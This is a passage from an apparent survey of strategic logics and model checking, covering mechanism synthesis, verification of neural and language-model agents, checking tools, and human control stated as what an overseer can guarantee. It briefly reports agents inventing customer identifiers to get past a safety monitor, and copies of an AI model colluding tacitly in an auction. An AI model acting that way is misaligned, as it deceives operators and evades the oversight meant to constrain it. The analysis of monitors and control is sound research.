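A designer could also start from the properties and use a computer to find rules that have them. *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a satisfiability problem, asking whether there is a game in which the SL[F] formula reaches a given value. As with ordinary strategy logic, the problem is undecidable in general but becomes decidable if the set of moves is fixed or the agents take turns. For SL[F], the propositions must also be limited to finitely many values, chosen in advance.

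Their algorithm lists the values the formula could have and, starting from the highest, looks for a game that reaches each one. It returns the first game it finds. In one example, eight rules describe a Japanese auction, in which the price rises step by step and bidders drop out until only one is left. A ninth rule requires that, for every combination of valuations, some Nash equilibrium is efficient and individually rational. Mittelmann and colleagues prove that a game satisfying all nine rules exists, so the algorithm would find one.

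Numerical values are particularly useful when no mechanism can meet every requirement. Theorems by Green and Laffont and by Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in certain settings, no mechanism can be efficient in equilibrium while its payments sum to zero. Ordinary satisfiability checking would just return "no". If the formula includes the total value instead of a yes-or-no test for efficiency, the algorithm returns the rules with the highest total.

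This method is far from practical. It takes triply exponential time in the examples, and one of the exponentials comes from requiring that an equilibrium exists. Mittelmann and colleagues reply that the running time depends only on the length of the formula, which is usually short. But their formula repeats the equilibrium requirement for every combination of valuations, nine times for the server auction. They report no experiments, and in their examples the designer has already written down most of a known auction.

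The strategies in this method also have perfect recall and full information, because synthesis with memoryless strategies is undecidable even if the moves are fixed or the agents take turns. So a designer who derives rules this way has to check them separately for bidders with private valuations. *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2025) covers both checking and synthesis in one framework, with the same polynomial-memory result for checking and the same two decidable cases for synthesis.

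| Task | Strategies | Restrictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check rules with private valuations | memoryless | finitely many valuations | PSPACE-complete |
| Check rules with chance and expectations | memoryless | finitely many valuations | triply exponential memory |
| Derive rules | perfect recall, full information | finitely many values, and fixed moves or turn-taking | triply exponential time in the examples |

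Related logics cover more specialised auctions. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) limits bidders to short lists of rules, as NatATL does. Checking is again PSPACE-complete, but the paper leaves building a model checker to future work. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) studies sellers who pay buyers to invite their friends. In one example, a seller who has €5 and accepts the best bid of €2 ends up with €7. If the seller instead spends the €5 on an invitation that reaches a buyer who will pay €9, the seller ends up with €9.

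### Proofs that cover every case

The 36 comparisons cover only three valuations and two bidders, but a short proof covers any number of either. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest competing bid, whatever its own bid was. A bidder therefore wants to win if its valuation is above the highest competing bid and to lose if its valuation is below it, and an honest bid achieves this.

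Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, used a computer to check proofs of this general kind. They wrote an agent's utility as a program and compared a run in which the agent is honest with one in which it may report anything. The mechanism is incentive compatible if the honest run always yields at least as much utility. They gave the first formal proof that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, is truthful. They also verified a construction that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism in which honesty is best on average. Their proof holds for any number of agents and for infinitely many possible valuations.

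This generality required human work. Barthe and colleagues had to annotate the program with intermediate facts. Automatic solvers then proved all but three of the remaining steps, and the researchers proved those three by hand in the proof assistants Coq and EasyCrypt. Human work can also extend what model checking covers. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), one team simplified the second-price auction in two ways, and the model checker SPIN then verified strategy-proofness for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second.

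Language models now do much of this work. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 papers, mostly from economics and computation, that language models have translated into the proof-checking language Lean, with shared definitions for auctions and VCG. Translating one paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription. Somebody still has to confirm that each Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, and Garg reports that most errors occur in translating these statements. A general proof is therefore becoming the better option for a standard auction. Model checking remains attractive for draft rules that may well be wrong, because it can find a profitable lie without anyone looking for a proof.

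### Rules for AI agents

The papers on mechanism design in strategy logic use examples from economics, and none applies its method to auctions between deployed AI agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* comes closer. It runs a VCG-style auction between language-model agents but uses no strategic formulas. In 30 trials per model, one model always bid its exact valuation, while another did so only 3.3% of the time, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the right bidder every time.

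People also misreport their preferences when honesty is best. Barthe and colleagues cite a matching system for psychology graduate programmes in Israel in which nearly 20% of applicants clearly did so, although they could not gain by it. Barthe and colleagues suggest giving participants a formal proof that their own computers can check. A software agent could run such a check before every auction, but it would still have to act on the result.

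Strategy-proofness holds whether or not the other bidders are rational. If an owner programs *a* to bid honestly in the second-price auction, no other bid would have served *a* better, no matter how strangely *b* behaves. But efficiency and revenue depend on what all the bidders do.

Strategy-proofness also doesn't prevent collusion. Suppose the hour is worth 2 euros to *a* and 3 to *b*. With honest bids, *b* wins and pays 2. If *a* bids 1 instead, *b* pays 1, and *a* is no worse off because it would have lost anyway. Copies of the same AI model might arrive at this arrangement without explicit agreement. A designer can test for collusion by replacing u_a in the formula with u_a + u_b and letting both agents deviate together, and the second-price auction fails this test.

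## Can systems with neural networks inside be verified in this way?

Every algorithm so far needs a model that specifies, in a table or in rules, what each agent can do and what happens next. A neural network comes with no such table, because it is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using weights set by training. Suppose H uses a network to supervise the shared server, and the network takes the processor load and response time as inputs and classifies whether there is a jam. Both measurements are real numbers, so even this small system has infinitely many states. Rounding the measurements would make the table finite but possibly wrong, because the network may give different answers for two inputs that round to the same value.

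### Networks as part of an agent

One solution keeps the interpreted system, in which each agent has a local state, and replaces one part of the agent with a network. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, used networks for perception. An agent's local state consists of a private part and a *percept*, which is what the network reports about the surroundings. Each step has three stages:

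1. All agents choose moves, following ordinary program rules that depend on their local states.
2. The private states and the environment change.
3. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the new situation.

The network can also choose the moves itself. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies a model of this kind. In one of its examples, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent picks a direction but may slip to the left or right of that direction.

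If an agent uses its neural network only for perception, it still has choices to make, so we can ask what it can guarantee. If the network chooses the moves, it is itself a strategy and leaves no choices open. Checking that the network reaches its goal however the environment behaves therefore tests only one of the strategies that could make ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ true. Success proves ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, but failure doesn't disprove it, because another strategy might still work.

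### Turning a network into inequalities

The networks in these studies mostly consist of units that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output x = max(0, z), a function called ReLU. It has two straight pieces, and a yes-or-no variable δ can record which piece applies. If z lies between −4 and 6, the unit is equivalent to

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ 6δ, x ≤ z + 4(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force x = z. With δ = 0, the first and third force x = 0. A set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), and commercial solvers exist for such programs. To check a property over k steps, a verifier proceeds as follows:

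1. Write inequalities for the set of starting states, for example all altitude differences between 88 and 92 feet.
2. For each step, add a copy of the inequalities for the networks, the agents' rules and the environment.
3. Add the negation of the property.
4. Ask the solver for a solution.

A solution describes a run that violates the property. If no solution exists, the property holds from all of the infinitely many starting states, which no number of test runs could establish.

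This method can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is NP-complete, and every ReLU unit adds a yes-or-no variable at every step. Branching adds more work, since each move on the frozen lake has up to three results and ten steps can produce 3^10 = 59,049 paths. Akintunde and colleagues therefore also generate many small programs instead of a single large one, solve them in parallel and stop at the first violation.

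### What a limit on the number of steps leaves out

A proof for k steps does not cover step k + 1. Akintunde and colleagues intend the method for finding "shallow bugs", which appear soon after the start, and cite experience that many bugs are shallow. That is a good reason to look for bugs this way, but weak evidence that a system without shallow bugs is safe.

No algorithm can remove the limit in general, because it is provably undecidable whether a system with a neural agent eventually reaches a given condition, even if the environment is deterministic. The proof stores a Turing machine's tape in two real numbers, one for each side of the head, with the nearest cell as the first decimal digit. Suppose the left number is 0.12 and the right number is 0.201. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the left number becomes (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. Multiplying the right number by ten gives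 2.01, so the head now reads 2 and the right number becomes 0.01.

The undecidability proof for ATL with imperfect information needs two agents with overlapping views and an opponent. Here, verification is undecidable even with one agent whose network always gives the same output. But this second proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so its state space is finite, although four 32-bit numbers already allow 2^128 states.

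### Two aircraft and their pilots

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues extended the verification of such systems to strategic formulas. They used a bounded fragment of ATL*, with formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X^k φ, which means "A can bring about φ at step k". To encode one step, the program uses a binary variable for each joint move of A, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and includes the inequalities for *every* reply by the other agents. Model checking this fragment is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose complements are in NEXP. The paper describes its tool, VENMAS, as the first for strategic properties of systems with neural components.

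The test case is a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each advisory the system may have issued last, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. Every second, a network issues a new advisory, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from those the advisory permits. The encounters begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when they are less than 100 feet apart vertically, the upper limit of the danger zone. The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe is true if one pilot can ensure a safe distance after k seconds. A weaker formula is true if the other pilot cannot prevent it. As in matching pennies, the weaker formula can be true when the stronger one is false.

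The pilot in this model knows only the aircraft's own climb rate and the last advisory. But strategies need not be uniform, so ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe can be true even when the pilot cannot work out which acceleration is right. That is a serious problem for a warning system, whose purpose is to tell the pilot what to do. The requirement ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X^k safe avoids it, because it is true only if safety holds whichever permitted accelerations the pilots choose.

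Both papers fix the number of agents in advance. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, make that number a parameter, in order to verify systems with arbitrarily many neural-symbolic agents.

### Networks that remember

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so an agent controlled by one can base its moves on the past. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies systems of such agents against any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas express temporal properties, not strategic ones. The networks fix every agent's moves, and only the environment can vary.

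The method first calculates lower and upper bounds for each variable, step by step. These bounds are quick to compute but can be much wider than the true range. In a small example, the network adds y₁ − y₂ to its previous output and replaces negative results with 0. Taken separately, y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, so the upper bound on the output grows to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. But y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, and y₁ is never larger than y₂, so the output is always 0. When the bounds don't settle the question, the method solves an exact MILP, using the bounds to fix some of the yes-or-no variables beforehand.

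For formulas without a time limit, the problem is again undecidable, but two techniques sometimes give an answer. The program can refute "eventually p" by finding a path that returns to an earlier state without reaching p, since the system could repeat that loop for ever. It can prove "always p" by finding an *invariant*, a set of states that contains all the starting states, that the system never leaves, and in which p holds.

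Hosseini and colleagues tested this on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. In one task, a cart must keep a pole balanced. For each of four limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, the program took 5 to 12 seconds to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units always keeps the pole within the limit. A network with one layer of 16 units failed every check within three seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the program found a proof for 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but ran out of time at 6 and 18 degrees, even though a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within those wider limits.

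A second task is landing a spacecraft in wind, using a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The table shows how many seconds three methods took to check that the craft's tilt is below 18 degrees after a given number of steps.

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,295 | 84 | 56 |
| 10 | over the limit | 1,784 | 453 |

The newest method is about four times as fast as its predecessor at ten steps, but ten steps cover only the beginning of a landing. In a third task, two or four agents, each with two layers of eight units, had to cover landmarks without colliding. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the physics of these tasks with straight-line segments, so the proofs apply to an approximation of each task.

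### Neural perception in games with chance

Stochastic games offer another way to deal with infinitely many states. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) give each agent a neural network that classifies what the agent perceives. A classifier has finitely many possible outputs, so it divides a continuous space into finitely many regions. In their example, two cars compete for parking spots in a square, and the network assigns each position to one of 16 cells.

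The cells alone are not enough, because two positions in one cell can lead to different cells after the same move. The algorithm therefore works backwards through the network to find which positions produce each percept, and divides the square further where necessary. Under suitable restrictions on the model, each round of value iteration gives a value that is constant on each of finitely many regions, so a program can store it. Yan and colleagues prove that the values converge if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This strategic result has no fixed horizon, but it assumes that the agents' strategies can use the full state, including details their networks do not detect.

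A later version drops this assumption for one side. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) pairs an agent that relies on its network with an opponent that sees everything, and applies the method to a vehicle facing a pedestrian and to a pursuit. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes equilibria over a limited number of steps for agents that are not direct opponents. It shows that working backwards from the last step can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, so it improves an approximate solution round by round instead.

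### Agents built on language models

Suppose *a* and *b* are now agents built on large language models. Each reads text and writes text, and some of what it writes is a command to a tool, such as a web browser or the server. A strategic model of such an agent would need three things:

- **Moves:** everything the agent can write or do in each state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 pieces.
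- **Observations:** its instructions, the messages it receives and the results its tools return. It normally cannot see another agent's reasoning, so information is imperfect.
- **Memory:** the text so far, up to some maximum length.

Encoding the network as inequalities does not help with a large language model, which has billions of weights. One of the collision-avoidance networks, by comparison, has about 13,000.

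For a worst-case guarantee, however, nobody has to model the network. If the server accepts only two commands, *a* either requests or waits, whatever it writes. "H can undo a jam" then holds for any language model behind *a* and *b*. The network matters when we want to know what an agent *will* do. It also matters when the agent belongs to the coalition, since ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩φ means that a joint strategy exists, not that two language models would find it and keep to it. (In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, language models propose strategies and a model checker then checks them.)

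The hard part is listing every move. An agent that can run code or write to other agents can do much more than request and wait. Its tools also change. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each new tool adds moves that an earlier proof did not cover.

### What researchers check instead

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. Only two verify systems of several agents, and neither uses ATL, ATL* or a solution concept from game theory. One combines the task plans of several robots into a single automaton and checks LTL formulas. The other places the language model inside a finite-state machine, treats it as a component that may return any answer, and checks CTL formulas, which comes close to a worst-case analysis. The count is rough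 because a later check found 11 relevant papers outside the 38.

Dantas and colleagues note that ATL is undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, which they consider the realistic case. The theorem does not apply to a language model, because its memory has a maximum length. But far too many texts fit into that memory for a program to go through them all.

Some tools check an agent's workflow before it runs. AgentProof, for example, checks a graph that shows which components may run after which others, and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55% violated a rule about human approval. This method works only if developers fix the graph in advance, but most deployed agents plan as they go. Model checkers for agents' plans have handled 5 to 30 actions.

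Other tools check each action just before it happens. Agent-C restricts what the model can write so that its tool calls obey rules about their order. With GPT-5 (2025), this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%. The agent's task score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* applies message checks to bargaining over Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents. For example, its software rejects an offer with the wrong turn number or a change to the deadline. In the experiment, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The total value reaches its maximum of 400 if each agent takes all of its preferred good. An even split of both goods yields 300,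 or 75% of the maximum.

| Model | Fixed message format, no checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 83% |

The checks made results less variable but hardly changed the average. An even split breaks no rule, so a check on messages would not reject it. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones might find the better trade without help.

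### Checking messages and guaranteeing outcomes

A runtime check examines only the history so far. It can detect a violation of "never p" when it happens, or block the action that would cause it. But no finite record of messages can violate "the server will eventually serve *a*", and no record shows what an agent could have done instead. What an agent can guarantee depends on all the histories that the agents' choices allow, so establishing it requires a model of the system.

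Checking each request separately does not prevent jams on the shared server, because the two requests that cause a jam are each permitted on their own. Suppose instead that a program M receives all requests before the server does and can hold one back when two arrive together. If we add M to the model as an agent, ⟨⟨M⟩⟩G¬jam is true in idle. This guarantee covers the whole system and holds whatever *a* and *b* write, as long as they have no other route to the server.

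M still cannot get *a* served, because it can stop requests but cannot make them. In one study in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customers' transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks, and the monitor blocked those attempts too. The study tested only two open-weight models on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures. A formula for what the operators wanted would have to combine "always safe" with "eventually done", and the second part depends on the agent as well as the monitor.

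## What have the model checkers managed to verify?

Researchers have built model checkers for strategic logics since the late 1990s. The first for ATL was MOCHA, which seems to be no longer available (Hausmann, Humml and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*).

The most widely used tool since then is MCMAS, which checks ATL and knowledge formulas. Its extension MCMAS-SLK handles strategy logic, and another, MCMAS-SL[1G], handles the one-goal fragment. MCMAS can search for uniform strategies, but this was never its main purpose. STV (Strategic Verifier) specialises in uniform strategies for agents without memory.

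Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, say that MCMAS and STV are hard to extend, poorly documented and difficult for anyone without training in formal methods. Their tool, VITAMIN, has separate modules for the logics, the types of model and the algorithms. Users who cannot write a model file can answer questions about the agents, states and moves instead. They published no speed measurements with the tool, arguing that a comparison would be meaningless because VITAMIN can incorporate the algorithms of other tools.

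| Tool | What it checks | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | ATL, full sight | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS | ATL and knowledge | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS-SLK, MCMAS-SL[1G] | strategy logic, one-goal fragment | decision diagrams |
| STV | ATL, partial sight, no memory | approximation and smaller models |
| VITAMIN | several logics, including ATL and NatATL | interchangeable modules |
| ATL\*AS | ATL*, full sight | decision diagrams and automata |

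EVE, for equilibria, and PRISM-games, for games with chance, answer different questions.

### Decision diagrams

Symbolic model checkers compute with conditions on variables instead of with individual states. They usually store these conditions as *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the model's variables, with identical parts appearing only once.

How much this helps depends on the model. Hausmann and colleagues compared MCMAS with COOL, a model checker that lists every state. MCMAS was consistently faster in a test where knights decide each round whether to defend their own castle or attack another. In a second test, where several agents each pick a number and the sum determines which of ten states comes next, COOL overtook MCMAS as the number of options grew.

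COOL did this by first computing the effectivity function, which lists the sets of states that each coalition can force. With only ten states, many combinations of numbers have the same effect, so these lists stay short no matter how many numbers the agents can choose from. But the comparison leaves out the time needed to compute the lists, and that time rises steeply with the number of moves.

### How far ATL\*AS gets

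*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for ATL\* that can treat paths as infinite or finite. For infinite paths, it turns the problem into a parity game. Finite paths need only a simpler automaton, and checking them was often several orders of magnitude faster. Finite paths suit an attack or a negotiation that has to end, but not a server that should run forever.

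In one test, a model checker had to determine whether a coalition can bring a counter to its maximum within a limited number of steps. The version that lists every state took more than 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the version that uses decision diagrams took less than 1.5 hours on one with over 3 million. A counter is very regular, though, so decision diagrams may help less with less regular models.

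Longer formulas caused problems much sooner. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the researchers checked whether two agents could make the counter pass a series of values in order. The checking time grew roughly linearly up to 11 values and exponentially after that. From 19 values on, all three programs that ATL\*AS uses to translate formulas into automata ran out of resources. This fits the theory, in which the doubly exponential running time of ATL\* model checking comes from the formula, not the model.

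For infinite paths, the researchers compared ATL\*AS with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduler that shares a resource among several processes. The formula states that each process can make sure it never waits for ever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS (seconds) | MCMAS-SL[1G] (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 21 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 | 234 |
| 5 | 113 | 6.9 | 4,339 |
| 6 | 257 | 21 | 60,851 |

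With six processes, ATL\*AS is about 2,800 times as fast as MCMAS-SL[1G], which takes almost 17 hours. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the speedup to smaller automata, a newer algorithm for parity games and the simpler logic. But a model with 257 states is tiny. The property is also weaker than it may sound, because a process that gives up also counts as no longer waiting.

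### An attacker and two defenders

The same researchers also modelled an attack on five servers, based on a simulator for training cyber-defence agents. The attacker scans a server for weaknesses, breaks in and then tries to gain administrator rights. Two defenders can monitor a server, remove an intruder's programs or reinstall the server. Each of these actions uses part of a shared budget. ATL\*AS checked versions with over a million states in less than an hour.

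ATL\*AS assumes perfect information, but real defenders would not see everything the attacker does, so the researchers approximated partial information with a heuristic. Each defender has a suspicion level of 0, 1 or 2 for each server and updates it after monitoring that server. The level determines which actions the defender may take there. The researchers tried four ways of setting the level and searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee ⟨⟨D₁,D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised_1 over ten steps.

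| How defenders set the suspicion level | Smallest budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional: danger of the warning signs, as a share of the maximum | 10 |
| Aggressive: highest level at any critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: total danger of the signs, compared with fixed thresholds | 14 |
| Diversity: number of different kinds of sign | 14 |

The rule limits what the defenders may do, but it does not make their strategies uniform, because a defender's choice among the permitted actions can still depend on the attacker's true position. For example, a defender might monitor the server that the attacker has just entered, with no evidence of where to look. Real defenders who follow the proportional rule therefore need a budget of *at least* 10, and may need more. Defenders who are free to ignore the rule might manage with less, for instance by reinstalling a server on a hunch. So we cannot read the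 figures as budgets that would keep a real network safe.

The formula is also weaker on finite paths than it looks. There, "from some point on, always p" is true whenever p holds in the last state, so an attacker who copies confidential data in step 5 and loses access in step 9 has not violated the property.

The researchers say they made this choice because model checking ATL* with partial sight and perfect recall is undecidable. But an attack that lasts at most ten steps has only finitely many histories, so an exact check is possible in principle, though hard because there are so many strategies.

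### Approximating what agents can do with partial sight

STV can avoid an exact search by using the approximate method behind the SELENE results. The method checks an easier and a harder version of the formula and gives an answer only if both have the same result. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* explains how to construct the two versions for memoryless agents under the subjective reading. The easier version, or upper approximation, assumes that the agents can see everything.

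The harder version, or lower approximation, works backwards from the goal as in ordinary ATL but applies a stricter test. For a single agent, it counts a state as winning only if the same move works from every state the agent cannot distinguish from it. Everything that happens before the agent notices a change counts as a single step. For coalitions, the test also requires common knowledge.

In the server example, two kinds of jam look the same to H. With full sight, H could clear either one, so the upper approximation returns yes. No single key clears both, so the lower approximation returns no. Because the two approximations disagree, the method cannot decide whether H can clear the jam. If H can inspect the server first, both return yes.

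The approximations can save a lot of time. In a voting model with 3,375 states, a coercer can make sure that each voter either obeys or gets punished. MCMAS had not confirmed this after 48 hours, while the two approximations together took less than a fifth of a second. But MCMAS was also fast when no winning strategy existed.

In tests on the last few tricks of a bridge game, the approximations always agreed. One case had 2.4 million states, and its lower approximation took 76 hours. These games used at most 20 cards, and the gap between the approximations grows with larger decks. When the declarer saw cards only at the end of each trick, up to a fifth of the cases remained undecided.

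To get an exact answer, STV can search through strategies and discard those it can show are no better than others. *On Domination and Control in Strategic Ability* (Kurpiewski, Knapik and Jamroga, 2019) compares partial strategies by the states where they take control and the states where they hand it back to the environment.

### Leaving out unnecessary orderings

When agents act at their own pace, a model has to cover every order in which their actions could happen. Ten independent actions produce 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each combination of finished and unfinished actions. If the order makes no difference to the property being checked, we can keep just one order, which leaves 11 states. This is called *partial-order reduction*, and the program can build the smaller model without constructing the full one.

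*Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2020) shows that a partial order reduction developed for linear temporal logic also preserves what memoryless agents can achieve when they see only part of the system's state. The result applies to formulas without the "next" operator X or nested strategic operators. For trains that share a tunnel, the full model grows exponentially with the number of trains, while the reduced model grows linearly. For a voting model with seven voters, the reduction removed 62% of the states and up to 70% of the transitions.

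The method fails for agents that see everything, because they can react to the order in which others act, and the reduction removes some of those orders. For example, such a controller can eventually get both trains into the tunnel in the full model, but not in the reduced one.

Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020) found that the underlying models did not distinguish properly between an agent that makes a choice and the agents it affects. They changed the definitions and proved that the reduction still works. In *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall*, Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) extended the reduction to agents with memory. They knew of only one earlier attempt at a practical method for such agents, and no implementation of it was available.

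### Real systems and invented ones

The table compares some of the main case studies, including several from earlier sections.

| System | Origin | Property | Size | Result | Fault in a real design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vVote | used in a 2014 state election | voter can check her vote | one voter's procedure | true in the model | no |
| Exchange of a message for a receipt | published protocols | fairness | two parties and a trusted third party | false for three protocols | yes |
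| Garay and MacKenzie's contract signing | published protocol | fairness | four signers | false | yes |
| SELENE | published protocol | coercer cannot tell that both voters disobeyed | 596,577 states | false | only a known risk in tiny elections |
| Bridge endgame | invented benchmark | declarer can win | 2.4 million states | true for the cards tested | – |
| Five servers under attack | invented, based on a simulator | defenders can keep out the attacker | ten steps | true with a budget of 10 to 14 | – |

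The clearest successes are the faults that MOCHA found in published protocols about twenty years ago. Those protocols have few participants, but their rules interact in ways that are easy to overlook. Most of the models with millions of states are benchmarks for measuring speed, and they don't represent real designs that could contain faults.

Some benchmarks are also unrealistic as games. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* criticises two popular ones, including an earlier version of the castle game, because their players forget moves they made a few steps earlier. The paper's approximations do not work on either benchmark.

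Systems in actual use remain hard to verify, as the study of Poland's postal vote found. Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues wrote in *STV+Reductions* (2021) that the number of states in voting procedures "prevents verification of anything but toy models". ATL\*AS has since made verification faster for agents that see the system's full state, but voters and coercers see only part of it.

### Language models that propose strategies

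A language model can help find a strategy, because checking a given strategy is much easier than finding one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* applies this idea to NatATL, in which strategies are short lists of rules. The language model Qwen3-32B reads the game and the goal and proposes a list for each member of the coalition. VITAMIN then checks whether the lists are short enough and guarantee the goal. If they fail, the language model gets an explanation and can try again.

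The researchers built a collection of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The outcome was right in 92% of these. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, and in another 72 the language model found none, although an ordinary ATL check had not ruled one out.

The new method handled a game with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds, while an existing tool that searches through all short strategies timed out at 14 states. But the existing tool can prove that no short strategy exists, whereas the new method can prove this only when the ATL check finds no strategy of any length. Otherwise, a failed search is inconclusive.

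### Language models that write the formula

Researchers also use language models to translate requirements from English into ATL or ATL*. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts write 1,100 requirements with the correct formulas. They used 765 to train small open-weight models and 218 to test them.

| Model | Share of correct translations |
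|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-7B, with examples in the prompt | 0.46 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, trained and with examples in the prompt | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 0.86 |

With only 218 test items, the difference between 0.84 and 0.86 is within the margin of error. The scores are also estimates, because another language model judged every translation that did not exactly match the expert's formula. On a sample chosen to include many difficult cases, its verdicts matched those of human experts 82% of the time.

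The hardest sentences were those with two possible readings. "Both *a* and *b* can make sure that the server eventually serves somebody" might mean that each can do it alone:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(served_a ∨ served_b) ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F(served_a ∨ served_b).

Or it might mean that they can do it together: ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F(served_a ∨ served_b). On the shared server, the first formula is false in the idle state and the second is true. For sentences of this kind, a translation counted as correct only if it gave both readings. GPT-5.4 gave both for 68% of them and the trained Qwen-Coder-7B for 63%, although the test had only 31 such sentences.

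Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN. If a translation breaks the notation's rules, VITAMIN discards it and falls back on its own built-in method of generating formulas. But if the formula is well formed and has the wrong meaning, VITAMIN correctly checks a property the user didn't intend. For example, a designer who needs each agent to be able to act alone might get a result of "true" that holds only if the agents cooperate. Users are unlikely to notice the error, because the tool is meant for people who cannot read the formulas.

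Training makes this problem harder to detect. Untrained language models often wrote formulas in the wrong notation, which a parser can catch. Training removed most of these notation errors, and the remaining mistakes were mainly about who has the ability and whether agents act alone or together. Users can check a proposed strategy against the formula, but they can check the formula only against the English sentence. As a precaution, they could try the formula on a few tiny system models for which they already know the right answer. In this example, the shared server would expose the mistake, because *b* can stop *a* from getting anybody served.

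## Can human control over AI be stated as an ability of the human side?

Let *a* and *b* on the shared server be AI agents, and let H be the person responsible for them. One way to specify H's control is to state what H can guarantee whatever *a* and *b* do. *Correction* means that H can undo a bad outcome, and *prevention* means that H can keep it from happening:

- correction: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(jam → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle)
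- prevention: ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬jam

H can correct jams on this server but cannot prevent them, so the first formula is true and the second is false.

Correcting a jam afterwards is enough if the jam only wastes time, but not if it permanently deletes files. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for intervention beforehand, such as a confirmation prompt. If the server accepted requests only with H's approval, H could prevent jams by never approving two at once, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬jam would be true.

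According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. On the server, H would have to decide only when two requests arrive together, and could then hold one back while the other goes ahead.

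### What H needs besides a reset button

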